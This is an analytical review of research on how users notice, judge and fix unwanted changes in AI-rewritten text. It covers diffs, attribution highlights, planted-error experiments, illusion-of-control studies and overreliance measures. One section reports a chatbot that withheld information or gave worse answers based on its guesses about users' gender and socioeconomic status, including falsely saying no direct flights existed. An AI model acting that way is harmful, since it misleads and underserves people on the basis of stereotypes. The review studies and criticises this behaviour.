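A user can fix an unwanted change only if the software shows it, she looks at it, she judges correctly whether it matters, and she has a way to correct it. The office manager could fail to restore the Friday deadline to her email at any of these steps. The tool might show her only the new email, or she might skip the comparison it offers. She might take the missing date for harmless trimming, or notice the problem but have no way to restore the date without another rewrite.

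When users check changes, the losses at each step compound. Suppose a tool makes 90% of unwanted changes visible, and users look at 80% of those, judge 70% of what they look at correctly, and fix 90% of what they recognize as wrong. They then fix only about 45% of the unwanted changes (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). A perfect display would raise this to about 50%, so better displays alone can't help much if users don't look at the changes or can't judge them.

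### What a display can mark

A diff view works well when most of the text stays the same. A word-by-word diff of the two boiler emails would match only "the boiler", striking out ten of the original twelve words and marking eighteen new ones. The words "by Friday" would still be visible, but crossed out just like "Hi Tom".

*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on text revision, contrasts such string matching, which highlights surface changes, with methods that align passages by meaning. A tool that aligns by meaning might pair "by Friday" with "at your earliest convenience", so the office manager could see that a fixed deadline had become vague. But it could also pair the wrong passages, whereas a word-by-word diff marks every changed word.

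The attribution highlights in the prototype by Zhang and colleagues mark a control's influence in color. Clicking "funny" turns the words that the slider encouraged green and those it discouraged red. The color depends on a ratio:

φ = p(word, with all controls as set) ÷ p(word, with this control at zero)

In the earlier example with a joking word and a plain word, setting "funny" to λ = 2 raised the joking word's probability from 0.10 to 0.36. Its ratio is 3.6, so it would appear in green. The plain word's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.64, a ratio of 0.71, so it would appear in red if the model chose it. Ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 count as neutral. The software can calculate these ratios without running the model again, because it already has the probabilities from writing the text. For dropdowns and steppers, which change the prompt, GPT-5.3 searches the output for matching passages instead.

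Zhang and colleagues tested the color highlights by moving one slider up or down and recalculating the probability of each word in the existing text. The probabilities of highlighted words moved in the predicted direction 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for neutral words. Neutral words were supposed to be close to chance, or 50%, so the highlights are less informative than they would seem from the 81.4% alone. They do carry information about the particular slider, since agreement fell to 60.8% when the researchers moved a different one.

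The results also differed widely by color, which the average doesn't show. Green words moved as predicted 85.1% of the time, but red words did so only 58.1% of the time, less often than neutral words. A user who expects red words to fade as she turns the slider up would often be wrong. The test also kept the text fixed, whereas moving the slider in practice produces a new text, which may not contain the highlighted words.

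Attribution highlights can only mark words that are in the output. If the Formality slider caused the model to leave out "Friday", the new email contains no word to highlight, though the diff at least shows the deletion.

Participants rated their understanding of how prompt changes affected the output at 6.25 out of 7 with the prototype and 3.25 with chat, though the prototype's diagram of versions may have contributed to the difference. One participant used the highlights to discover that two parts of a prompt, emphasizing contributions and staying factually accurate, conflicted. But three of the 12 participants wanted the highlights to mark units larger than single words. One judged tone from the text as a whole and said, "I wouldn't judge through a single word." The study didn't test whether highlights helped anyone find an unwanted change.

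### Assumptions that the text doesn't reveal

A chatbot may also adapt its answer to what it has inferred about the user, who sees only that answer and has nothing to compare it with. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that shows these inferences in a panel beside the chat. The panel lists the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Simple classifiers derive the estimates from the model's activations. If the user changes an estimate, the software steers the activations toward the new value and regenerates the answer.

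Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, a version that displayed the chatbot's guesses about them, and a version that also let them change those guesses. Many used the controls to explore what the chatbot would tell someone else. One participant had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, which shrank to eight days when he set socioeconomic status to low. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses of some kind, and three got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

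The researchers found a starker case in their own tests. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set socioeconomic status to low, it said no direct flights were available. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

Such comparisons are a good way to spot possible problems, but they are weaker as proof. A regenerated answer can differ by chance, so the participant would have needed several itineraries at each setting to be sure that the setting explained the missing two days. Changing a guess by hand also shows how an assumption affects the model's answers, but not how often the model makes that assumption about real users. The panel's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Chen and colleagues did not collect participants' socioeconomic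 status, so they couldn't check the panel's guesses about it.

Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right. Trust often fell when people found stereotypes. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it felt as if a filter had been keeping information from her. Another participant asked the chatbot, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?" Their loss of trust was reasonable, because they had seen the answers get worse because of gender. The gain in trust is less justified, since a correct guess about someone's age doesn't show that an exercise plan is sound.

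Most participants were students or researchers, and the model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, dates from 2023. Current chatbots may no longer have these biases, or may have subtler ones. Later studies have tested displays of a model's internal state with more people. They also used small models, but the displays showed the chatbot's own traits instead of its guesses about the user.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a chart of traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, predicted from the model's activations. This group rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but revised their instructions no more often than the others and ended up with similar chatbots. They also reported more trust at the end (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but the change in trust did not differ significantly between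 the groups, so some of this gap may have existed before anyone saw the chart.

A larger study by the same team, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), found a clearer benefit. In it, 246 people talked with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated six of its traits. Some saw a chart that updated after every message, some saw a fixed chart, and some saw no chart. People who saw a chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the scores from the model's activations, and the updating chart helped more than the fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behavior, although their ratings were less accurate.

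One participant chose not to rely on the updating chart, saying, "I can read how the AI responded and know whether it was honest". This person gave the chatbot the highest possible score for empathy, although the chatbot's internal empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but the replies did read as supportive, so the participant may have described the text correctly. The chart also displayed the scores that the researchers used as the correct answers, though they point out that people had to combine many turns into one rating, not just copy a number. The study mainly shows that people can learn to read such a chart, and it didn't test whether reading it helps them reject a bad answer.

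### Whether people look

Users may not check what changed even when a tool shows it clearly. Some Textoshop users had trouble seeing what had changed, and DimSteer participants may not have read the diffs they opened. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a tool for long documents that highlights the model's changes and asks users to confirm them before they are applied. One participant said the highlighting saved time and effort when comparing versions, but many said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely, despite the confirmation dialogs.

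Making confirmation mandatory doesn't guarantee that people check, either. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers review the scientific literature. Language models draft research questions, search terms, summaries and a report. The user must approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report before the work can proceed. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes. Islam, Sami and colleagues then asked the participants how far they trusted the summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

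| Trust without checking (1 to 5) | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 or 5 | 22 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that 22 of the 63 participants (35%) would accept AI-generated summaries without further checking. Given the sample size, the true share among similar people could be from about 24% to 47%. More importantly, participants were only stating an attitude after a short trial. Nobody completed a full review, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone checked a summary against its source. Some of the 22 might check carefully if their own publication depended on it, and some of the 19 who said they would check might do so less than they say.

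The result still exposes a weakness in the design, because a user can pass each checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest stricter checks where mistakes would do the most harm, such as making users open a cited source or confirm a specific claim against the evidence. They haven't tested these checks, which would also take time, so requiring them for every change of tone would soon annoy users.

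*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a writing exercise in which students saw eight AI suggestions at once, followed by a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The format copied commercial tools. Such a note is easy to add, but it applies equally to all eight suggestions, so it doesn't help a student decide which one to check first.

### Catching planted errors

Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, tested more specific warnings in InkSync, a text editor that uses GPT-4. Instead of returning a new draft, the model proposes small edits. The editor displays each one as a diff, and the writer accepts or dismisses it. Three further features help with false information:

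- **Warn:** If an edit adds information that wasn't in the draft, the editor labels it as unverified.
- **Verify:** The writer can press a button to get suggested web searches for checking the claim.
- **Audit:** After the editing, a separate view highlights everything the model contributed, and an auditor marks each item as verified, incorrect or not sure.

For the warning, the model only has to detect whether a claim is new, not whether it is true. When the researchers labeled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's labels, their labels matched GPT-4's 97.5% of the time.

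In the main test of these features, 35 people adapted sales emails for a fictional travel agency. The researchers had told the model to include subtle factual errors in every other reply. Participants edited one email with diffs alone and another with the warnings and suggested searches as well.

| Average per person | Diffs alone | Diffs, warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
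| Wrong edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of wrong edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The first column is the most direct evidence here of what a diff can and can't do. People could see every word the model proposed to add and had to accept the edits before they entered the email, yet they accepted about three quarters of the false ones. A diff shows which words have changed, but not whether a claim is true. It also doesn't mark an error that appears in both versions, such as a wrong city name carried over from the first draft.

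Warnings and searches reduced over-reliance from about 77% of the wrong edits to about 57%. Limited time was probably one reason it stayed that high. Participants received 6.2 suggestions on average but started only 2.1 checks. A check took 44 seconds on average across the study, so checking every suggestion would have taken about four and a half minutes of a five-minute task.

The gain may also be partly due to the study's design. Participants apparently always did the task without warnings first, so they could have become more suspicious by the second email. The comparison counts only wrong edits, so it doesn't measure whether the warnings also made people reject more correct ones. About half of the suggestions were wrong, far more than in a usable product, and participants rated the system's accuracy 3.2 out of 5. People might check less if errors were rare.

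When emails were edited with warnings and then audited, people kept out or flagged 73% of the wrong edits, which implies that auditors found roughly half of those that editing had missed. An auditor can check the email without also trying to finish it, but the audit takes another five minutes of someone's time.

People miss some errors even when they can check the text against its source. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examined beginners who edited AI drafts of audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what a video shows. Most editors left some subtle errors, and mistakes about where things were in the picture were especially hard to spot. These editors could compare the draft with the video, whereas a travel agent who has never been to Madagascar can't judge a claim about it from memory.

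The office manager is better placed because she knows when she needs the boiler repaired. If she notices the struck-out "by Friday", she can judge the deletion at once. But the formal draft might also contain an invented claim that the law requires landlords to repair boilers within 24 hours. The displays would help her more with one of these problems than with the other.

| Display | Missing "by Friday" | Invented legal claim |
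|---|---|---|
| Diff view | Marks the deleted words | Marks the added words |
| Attribution highlight | Has nothing to mark | Marks any words the slider favored |
| New-information warning | Gives no warning, because nothing is new | Labels the claim as unverified |
| Suggested searches | Don't apply | Help her find out whether it is true |

A diff may therefore be enough for a writer who is adjusting the tone of a text whose facts she knows, if the changes are few and she reads the diff. It is much less useful to someone simplifying an article on an unfamiliar subject, because she can see that a sentence is gone but can't tell whether it mattered.

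### Putting a change right

Once a user has found a mistake, it is easiest to correct if the rest of the text stays the same. InkSync lets the writer dismiss one edit and keep the others. With a slider that rewrites the whole email, the office manager can't dismiss a single edit. She can undo the entire change, type "by Friday" herself or ask for another draft.

Chatbot users usually seem to correct an earlier message by sending another one. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) reports a survey of 17 people, in which 16 said they correct an earlier input with a follow-up message and six said they edit the earlier message where the software allows it. The group was small and technical, and they were asked about correcting prompts, not drafts. A follow-up message usually produces another rewrite, which the user also has to check.

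In the exercise in *Think Before You Accept*, students chose which of the eight suggestions they wanted, and the model then reprocessed the original draft and returned a revised version. Because the students approved descriptions of changes before seeing the new wording, the revision could differ from what they had approved. A user who picks a setting on a slider also makes her choice before seeing the new wording, so she needs a comparison of the two versions after the rewrite, however carefully she chose the setting.

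Corrections can also introduce errors. One of the novice describers changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only a red sauce that could not be identified. A good correction may also be lost. If the office manager restores the Friday deadline by hand and then moves the slider again, a tool that regenerates the email from the original prompt will discard her edit, and one that rewrites the current text may drop the date again. Letting her lock the words "by Friday" would prevent both problems.

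## Whether feeling in control makes people trust the output more and check it less

Many people who try text controls say they feel more in control than they do in a chat window, and that feeling could change how carefully they read the result. Suppose a man with a sore back moves a length slider and gets a short answer about ibuprofen that leaves out the warning about blood thinners. Because he adjusted the answer himself, he may see it as advice made for him and take the tablets. But adjusting it may also remind him that the decision is his and that he can question the answer, so he looks the drug up first.

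The first reaction fits what could be called the credibility hypothesis, that feeling in control makes the tool or its output seem more believable, and people who trust it more check it less. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues similarly predicted that people who trust a chatbot's answer are less likely to check its citations. The second reaction fits an empowerment hypothesis, that people are more willing to make the effort to check when they feel responsible for the result and able to change it.

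Both effects could occur in the same person. If they were about equally strong, they would cancel out, and a study would find no change in checking even though feeling in control had influenced people.

### An experiment with Gemini

*Shorter and Simpler* (Lee, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of these hypotheses. In the study, 194 people asked Google's chatbot Gemini four set questions about controversial health topics, chosen so that participants might suspect misinformation. Gemini at the time had options for making an answer shorter or longer. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group didn't customize the answers, another was free to explore the options, and the last had to customize. Everyone then answered questions about their sense of control, their satisfaction, how credible they found Gemini, and whether they intended to check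 the facts.

Customizing made people feel more in control. Those who felt more in control were more satisfied and found Gemini more credible, but they also intended more strongly to check the facts.

The researchers had expected customizing to reduce checking. *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, a summary of the same experiment by Lee, Hua and Alayoubi, describes two ways this might happen. Customizing might make people feel more in control, or it might lead to heuristic processing, which means judging an answer by quick cues instead of thinking through its content. In both cases, people would see Gemini as more credible and therefore check it less. The table compares the explanation based on control with the results.

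| Link | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customizing and sense of control | More control | More control |
| Sense of control and Gemini's credibility | More credible | More credible |
| Gemini's credibility and intention to check | Less checking | No effect found |
| Sense of control and intention to check | Less checking, through credibility | More checking |

The credibility hypothesis therefore failed only at the step from trust to checking. Even there, a sample of 194 has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so the study could easily have missed a weaker link. The choice of questions may also have hidden a link, because if a topic makes nearly everyone suspicious, even people who trust Gemini may plan to check. The office manager has no such reason to be suspicious of an email about her boiler.

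### What the mediation model can show

Lee and colleagues used a mediation model, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of something in between, called the mediator. Here the mediator is the sense of control. In simplified form, the model consists of two equations:

sense of control = a × customizing + other influences

intention to check = b × sense of control + c × customizing + other influences

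Customizing is 1 for people who had the options and 0 for people who didn't. The indirect effect, a × b, is the effect of customizing on checking through the sense of control. The direct effect, c, covers every other way customizing might affect checking. The total effect is a × b + c.

If customizing raised the sense of control by 0.8 points, and each extra point went with a 0.3-point rise in the intention to check, the indirect effect would be 0.24 points. But a shorter answer contains fewer claims to check, which could make the direct effect, c, negative. If c were −0.24, the total effect would be zero, and people with the options would intend to check no more than people without them. Lee and colleagues' finding of more checking concerns the indirect effect, but a company deciding whether to add such options needs to know the total effect.

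The two halves of the indirect effect also rest on different kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned who could customize the chatbot, so they can credit customizing with the rise in the sense of control. The link between feeling in control and looking things up is a correlation, which a personal trait could explain. For example, someone who likes to take charge may feel more in control of a chatbot and also be more inclined to look things up. The researchers adjusted for how often people used generative AI, their familiarity with it, their attitude toward it, and their trust in it, but those adjustments wouldn't remove the influence of a careful temperament or an interest in health.

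Customizing also changed the answers. A participant who pressed "shorter" may have wanted to check the new answer because it left things out, and may have found Gemini more credible because it was clearer. If so, the changes to the text would explain both results, and the feeling of control might have had little effect on either.

Finally, the participants reported what they intended to do, as did the users of the literature-review tool CoSLR who said they would trust its summaries unchecked. The researchers didn't observe whether either group followed through. People may check less than they intend to because checking takes time, and InkSync's users left most of the suggested edits unchecked. The participants also came from SONA, a system that universities use to recruit people for studies, usually students, who may be more used than other people to hearing that they should verify what a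 chatbot tells them.

The evidence about people's behavior is slight. In the DimSteer study, two more people opened the diff view while using sliders than while prompting, but they may just have been curious about what the slider did.

The study by Lee and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that feeling in control makes people careless, but it can't show that adding a Shorten button makes them careful. Their suggestion that merely customizing the style of responses may lead to socially responsible use goes well beyond this evidence.

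### Choosing a lottery ticket

The worry that control misleads people long predates chatbots. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. She argued that people have this illusion about games of chance that resemble games of skill, for example because they include choice, competition or active involvement.

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, report that 27 workers chose their own ticket and the experimenter gave tickets to the other 26. Shortly before the draw, Langer's team asked the workers how much they would sell their ticket back for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others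 wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days, while others learned them all at once. She then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the rest.

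However, a worker may ask a high price for a ticket without expecting it to win, because they like the player on it or dread selling it and then seeing it win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) therefore asked people more directly about their chances, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated how likely they felt they were to win. Those who chose averaged 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others averaged 5.45. Across the first nine experiments, which used lotteries and identical-looking chocolates, choosing made no detectable difference.

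People did bet more when choosing could improve their odds. In one lottery, all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, and people bet 18 cents on average whether or not they had chosen their number. In another, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, and people who chose their number bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for the rest. Their extra confidence was justified because they could pick the numbers with better odds.

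People who chose their own box gave slightly higher odds of winning in some experiments where a prize was hidden in one of several boxes. With three boxes, they put their chance at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% for people who were given a box. Klusowski and colleagues traced the gap to beliefs people already held, rather than to the act of choosing. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will take it if she can choose, and will then report a high chance of winning. If the computer picks, she gets the middle box only a third of the time, so she reports a high chance less often.

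Monson, James and colleagues repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 people (*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, 2024). Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the boxes unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who had been given one and 20.7% of those who gave their estimates before getting a box. Failures to reproduce Langer's effect go back at least to 1995, when Kühberger and colleagues ran four unsuccessful experiments, as *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts.

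There is some evidence on the other side. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reports that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and more likely to win.

Clark and Wohl also object that Klusowski and colleagues tested too narrow a version of Langer's idea. Real lottery players pick birthdays and avoid runs such as 1-2-3-4-5-6, so Clark and Wohl see choice as one of several things that can strengthen a belief people already hold.

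Unlike a lottery ticket, a text slider usually does change the result. If the office manager moves Formality to 5 and expects a more formal email, her confidence is reasonable, like that of the people who could pick the better numbers. But it would be an illusion to think the email was also more likely to be correct, because the slider doesn't control whether the email's claims are true. None of the lottery experiments tested whether real control over one quality creates false confidence about another.

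Langer's exchange experiment, in which people refused to exchange their tickets, may be a closer parallel. An office manager who has spent ten minutes adjusting a draft might turn down a better one, either because she overrates her own version or because she has become attached to it. But this is conjecture, and Klusowski and colleagues' experiments tested the effect of choosing, which is different from the gradual involvement in Langer's experiment.

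### Controls that do nothing

A working slider changes both the text and the user's sense of control, so a study that uses one can't easily separate the two effects. A sham control can help, because people can adjust it but it doesn't have the effect they expect. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious, although the dial did nothing.

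In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), which shares its main title with Langer's paper, Vaccaro and colleagues showed people a social media feed with or without controls for adjusting it. Some of the controls shuffled the posts at random. Viewers were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. A sham slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

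A later experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a sham slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each position, and others had no slider. Satisfaction barely differed between the groups. The largest gap, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, was about 0.13 points when converted to a seven-point scale.

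One reason is that only 28% of people with the sham slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control was 12%, compared with 8% without it, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. But participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

Hsu and colleagues also suggest why the original effect was larger. Vaccaro and colleagues' system showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a sham slider brought up new posts. In the later study, people could see more posts just by scrolling. If this is right, part of the extra satisfaction in the original study came from the new posts the slider brought up.

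The same problem would arise with text. A sham Formality slider that only regenerated the email would produce different wording each time, and one version might be better by luck. Because the text changed whenever she moved the slider, the user could easily credit the slider with the improvement.

Someone using a slider to adjust a text can compare the result with the slider's label, unlike someone browsing a feed. They would soon notice if the highest formality setting produced "Hi Tom", and even sooner if a length slider had no effect. A slider marked Accuracy would be much harder to test by reading, because a false sentence can look just like a true one. If feeling in control makes people trust a text too much, the effect is most likely with a label like Accuracy, where the user can see the setting but can't judge whether the text matches it.

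A real control can also have only a weak effect, like the "friendly" setting in the test of reweighting. A user who moved such a slider might still feel that she had shaped the text, particularly if she expected it to work.

Expectations can also raise people's opinion of their own performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI system would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them, but no one got any help. In an experiment with 369 people, those who believed in the system expected to do better. In another, 100 people did the puzzles both with and without the supposed help, and rated their performance higher when they thought they had it. Error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment.

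Expectations could also affect ratings in studies of text controls, because participants usually know which tool is new. None of the user studies of text controls described earlier included a sham slider, so we can't tell how much of the rise in felt control or success came from expecting the slider to work. The social media results suggest that expectation may explain only a small part, but browsing a feed for a minute is very different from trying to match a target text for 15 minutes.

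Vaccaro and colleagues also found that users often took responsibility when a control didn't do what they expected, even when its effects were random. This complicates the empowerment hypothesis, which depends on people checking more when they feel responsible. The office manager might conclude that she had chosen the wrong setting and keep moving the slider instead of questioning the draft.

### When people can adjust a forecast

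*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) measured whether people use an imperfect tool more when they can adjust it, whereas the experiments above measured feelings, bets and prices. Participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a standardized math test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which the researchers said were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

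In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
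| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecast by two percentiles as when they could adjust it by ten. The gap was three points, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the amount of control may still matter somewhat. Even so, a very small amount of control greatly increased how many people accepted the model. For text, this suggests that a slider with little effect could attract users almost as well as one that works properly, and that wide use of a control is poor evidence of how much effect it has.

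The third experiment comes closest to testing the credibility hypothesis. For a first round of ten forecasts, 818 people either had to use the model's figures unchanged or could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied with the process, and afterward had more confidence in the model relative to their own judgment. When everyone chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the figures chose to use the model unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

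That may have been partly because people who adjusted the forecasts saw how well their adjusted figures did, whereas those who had used the model unchanged got no feedback on their own ability. The effect also occurs with forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, being able to make small adjustments raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

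### When using the tool more is the right choice

In the forecasting experiments, relying more on the model mostly improved accuracy. In the second round of the third experiment, people who used only their own judgment were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.3, those who used it unchanged by 18.2, and those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. People had chosen their own method, so these groups aren't strictly comparable, but in the first two experiments, people who were allowed to adjust the model also forecast more accurately than people who weren't. Their adjustments often made the model's forecasts worse, but they did better overall because more of them used the model.

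A writer's position is different because she often knows things the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can improve a forecast when the forecaster has important information the algorithm lacks. The office manager knows her Friday deadline, so a tool that allowed only small changes to the draft would limit improvements she could easily make. She can also spot the missing date by reading the email, whereas a forecaster can't tell from a single forecast that it is wrong.

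So whether it is good for a writer to use a tool more depends on how the tool compares with her and how much she checks its drafts. Suppose 10% of the emails she writes herself contain a serious mistake, and so do 10% of the tool's drafts before she checks them. Suppose also that a slider raises her use of the tool from 32% of her emails to 76%, the same rise as in Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment. The table shows how many faulty emails she would send.

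| Situation | Emails drafted with the tool, of 100 | Share of the tool's mistakes she catches | Faulty emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slider | 32 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Slider, same checking | 76 | 50% | 6.2 |
| Slider, more checking | 76 | 80% | 3.9 |
| Slider, no checking | 76 | 0% | 10.0 |

If her checking stays the same, she accepts 3.8 faulty drafts from the tool instead of 1.6, but she sends fewer faulty emails in total because she writes fewer emails herself. A study that counted only the faulty drafts she accepted would make the slider look harmful. Her rate of over-reliance hasn't changed, since she still misses half of the tool's mistakes.

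The slider would increase the number of faulty emails only if she caught fewer than about 21% of the mistakes. This threshold depends on the invented error rates. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although one missing warning about warfarin could harm the man with the sore back more than better-written answers would help him.

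## How much of the model's writing and opinion users take over

Researchers can measure reliance from the finished text by checking which of the model's words, errors and opinions the writer kept. For editable controls, the most direct experiment would be to give some people a tone or length control and others a plain chat window, plant errors in the model's drafts, and count how many errors each group left in. A brief search turned up no such experiment. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mallavarapu and Gu counted the errors people accepted when using sliders.

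The evidence therefore comes from studies that planted errors but did not vary style controls, and from studies of overlap, opinion and authorship that planted no errors.

### Errors that people keep

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people worked with a chatbot set up to give them false information. In one task, they summarized a 700-word science article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 small errors. One error changed what sneezing flushes out from particulates to cells. In another task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of these errors that appeared in the finished text.

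The researchers also logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

A slider could remove some of that hand editing, because users can change a draft without rewriting its sentences themselves. If people notice errors because they edit by hand, they would notice fewer with a slider. But careful people may both edit more and notice more errors, and a slider would then make little difference to them. Liu and colleagues' logs can't show which explanation is right, because everyone used the same chat interface.

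Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) varied the interface, though not the style controls, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

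Over-reliance was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among people who considered a failed step. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's statement that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore sounds stronger than the result.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the abstract, most likely because it predicted wrong judgments but was described as predicting correct ones. According to that description, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly (odds ratio 0.45). But the analysis also ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of their raw accuracy, and it reverses the finding that people did worse on faulty drafts.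 If the description is wrong, looking for assumptions helped people judge drafts correctly.

Participants rated the question about a failed step as more helpful, but the group that answered it over-relied most. High ratings for a slider could be equally misleading about errors.

Some experiments have also changed the answer itself, as a length control would. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model. Explanations made people more likely to rely on its answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and contradictions within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

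A control that adds detail could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, and one that cuts detail could remove a contradiction that would have warned the reader. In Giskard's tests, many models made more errors when told to be brief. A length control might affect both how often the model is wrong and how readily people believe it, possibly in opposite directions.

### Words that people keep

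Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely people's writing resembled an AI suggestion. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks, one with a suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a finished paragraph for the task of judging a character's decision, and an outline for the task of rewriting the final scene from another character's point of view.

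The researchers compared wording, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. Their measure of wording, called Jaccard similarity, is the simplest:

overlap = different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either text

Suppose an office manager needs the boiler repaired by Friday, but a model suggests that she write "Please repair the boiler by Monday." The table shows two emails she might send.

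| Email | Words in both | Words in either | Overlap | Wrong day kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please repair the boiler by Friday | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | No |
| Could you mend our boiler before Monday? | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | Yes |

The correct email overlaps with the suggestion about four times as much as the faulty email does. A high overlap score shows that a writer used the model's words, but not whether she should have rejected them.

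Overlap also doesn't measure how much work a user put into a text. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gives the example of two writers whose texts both match the chatbot's exactly. One pasted the first draft, while the other spent ten minutes adjusting its tone and length. This is a particular problem for studies of sliders, because everything a slider produces is the model's text. Someone who spent an hour adjusting sliders without typing anything would score the same as someone who accepted the first draft.

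In Welzel and Vincent's study, seeing a suggestion raised the average overlap in wording only from 0.093 to 0.108 (p = .050). Texts written without seeing the suggestion still overlapped with it because everyone was writing about the same story. If each text had 150 distinct words, a text and the suggestion would share about 29 words instead of 26. The match in sentiment more than doubled, from 0.040 to 0.092 (p = .004), while the rise in similarity of meaning was not significant (p = .086).

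Most of the effect came from the finished paragraph. The outline significantly increased only the match in sentiment. Yet of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had seen the outline and 15 had seen the paragraph. People may have taken ideas from the outline that these measures missed, since an outline of a few headings contains little wording to copy. The two tasks also differed, so Welzel and Vincent can't tell how much of the effect came from the form of the suggestion.

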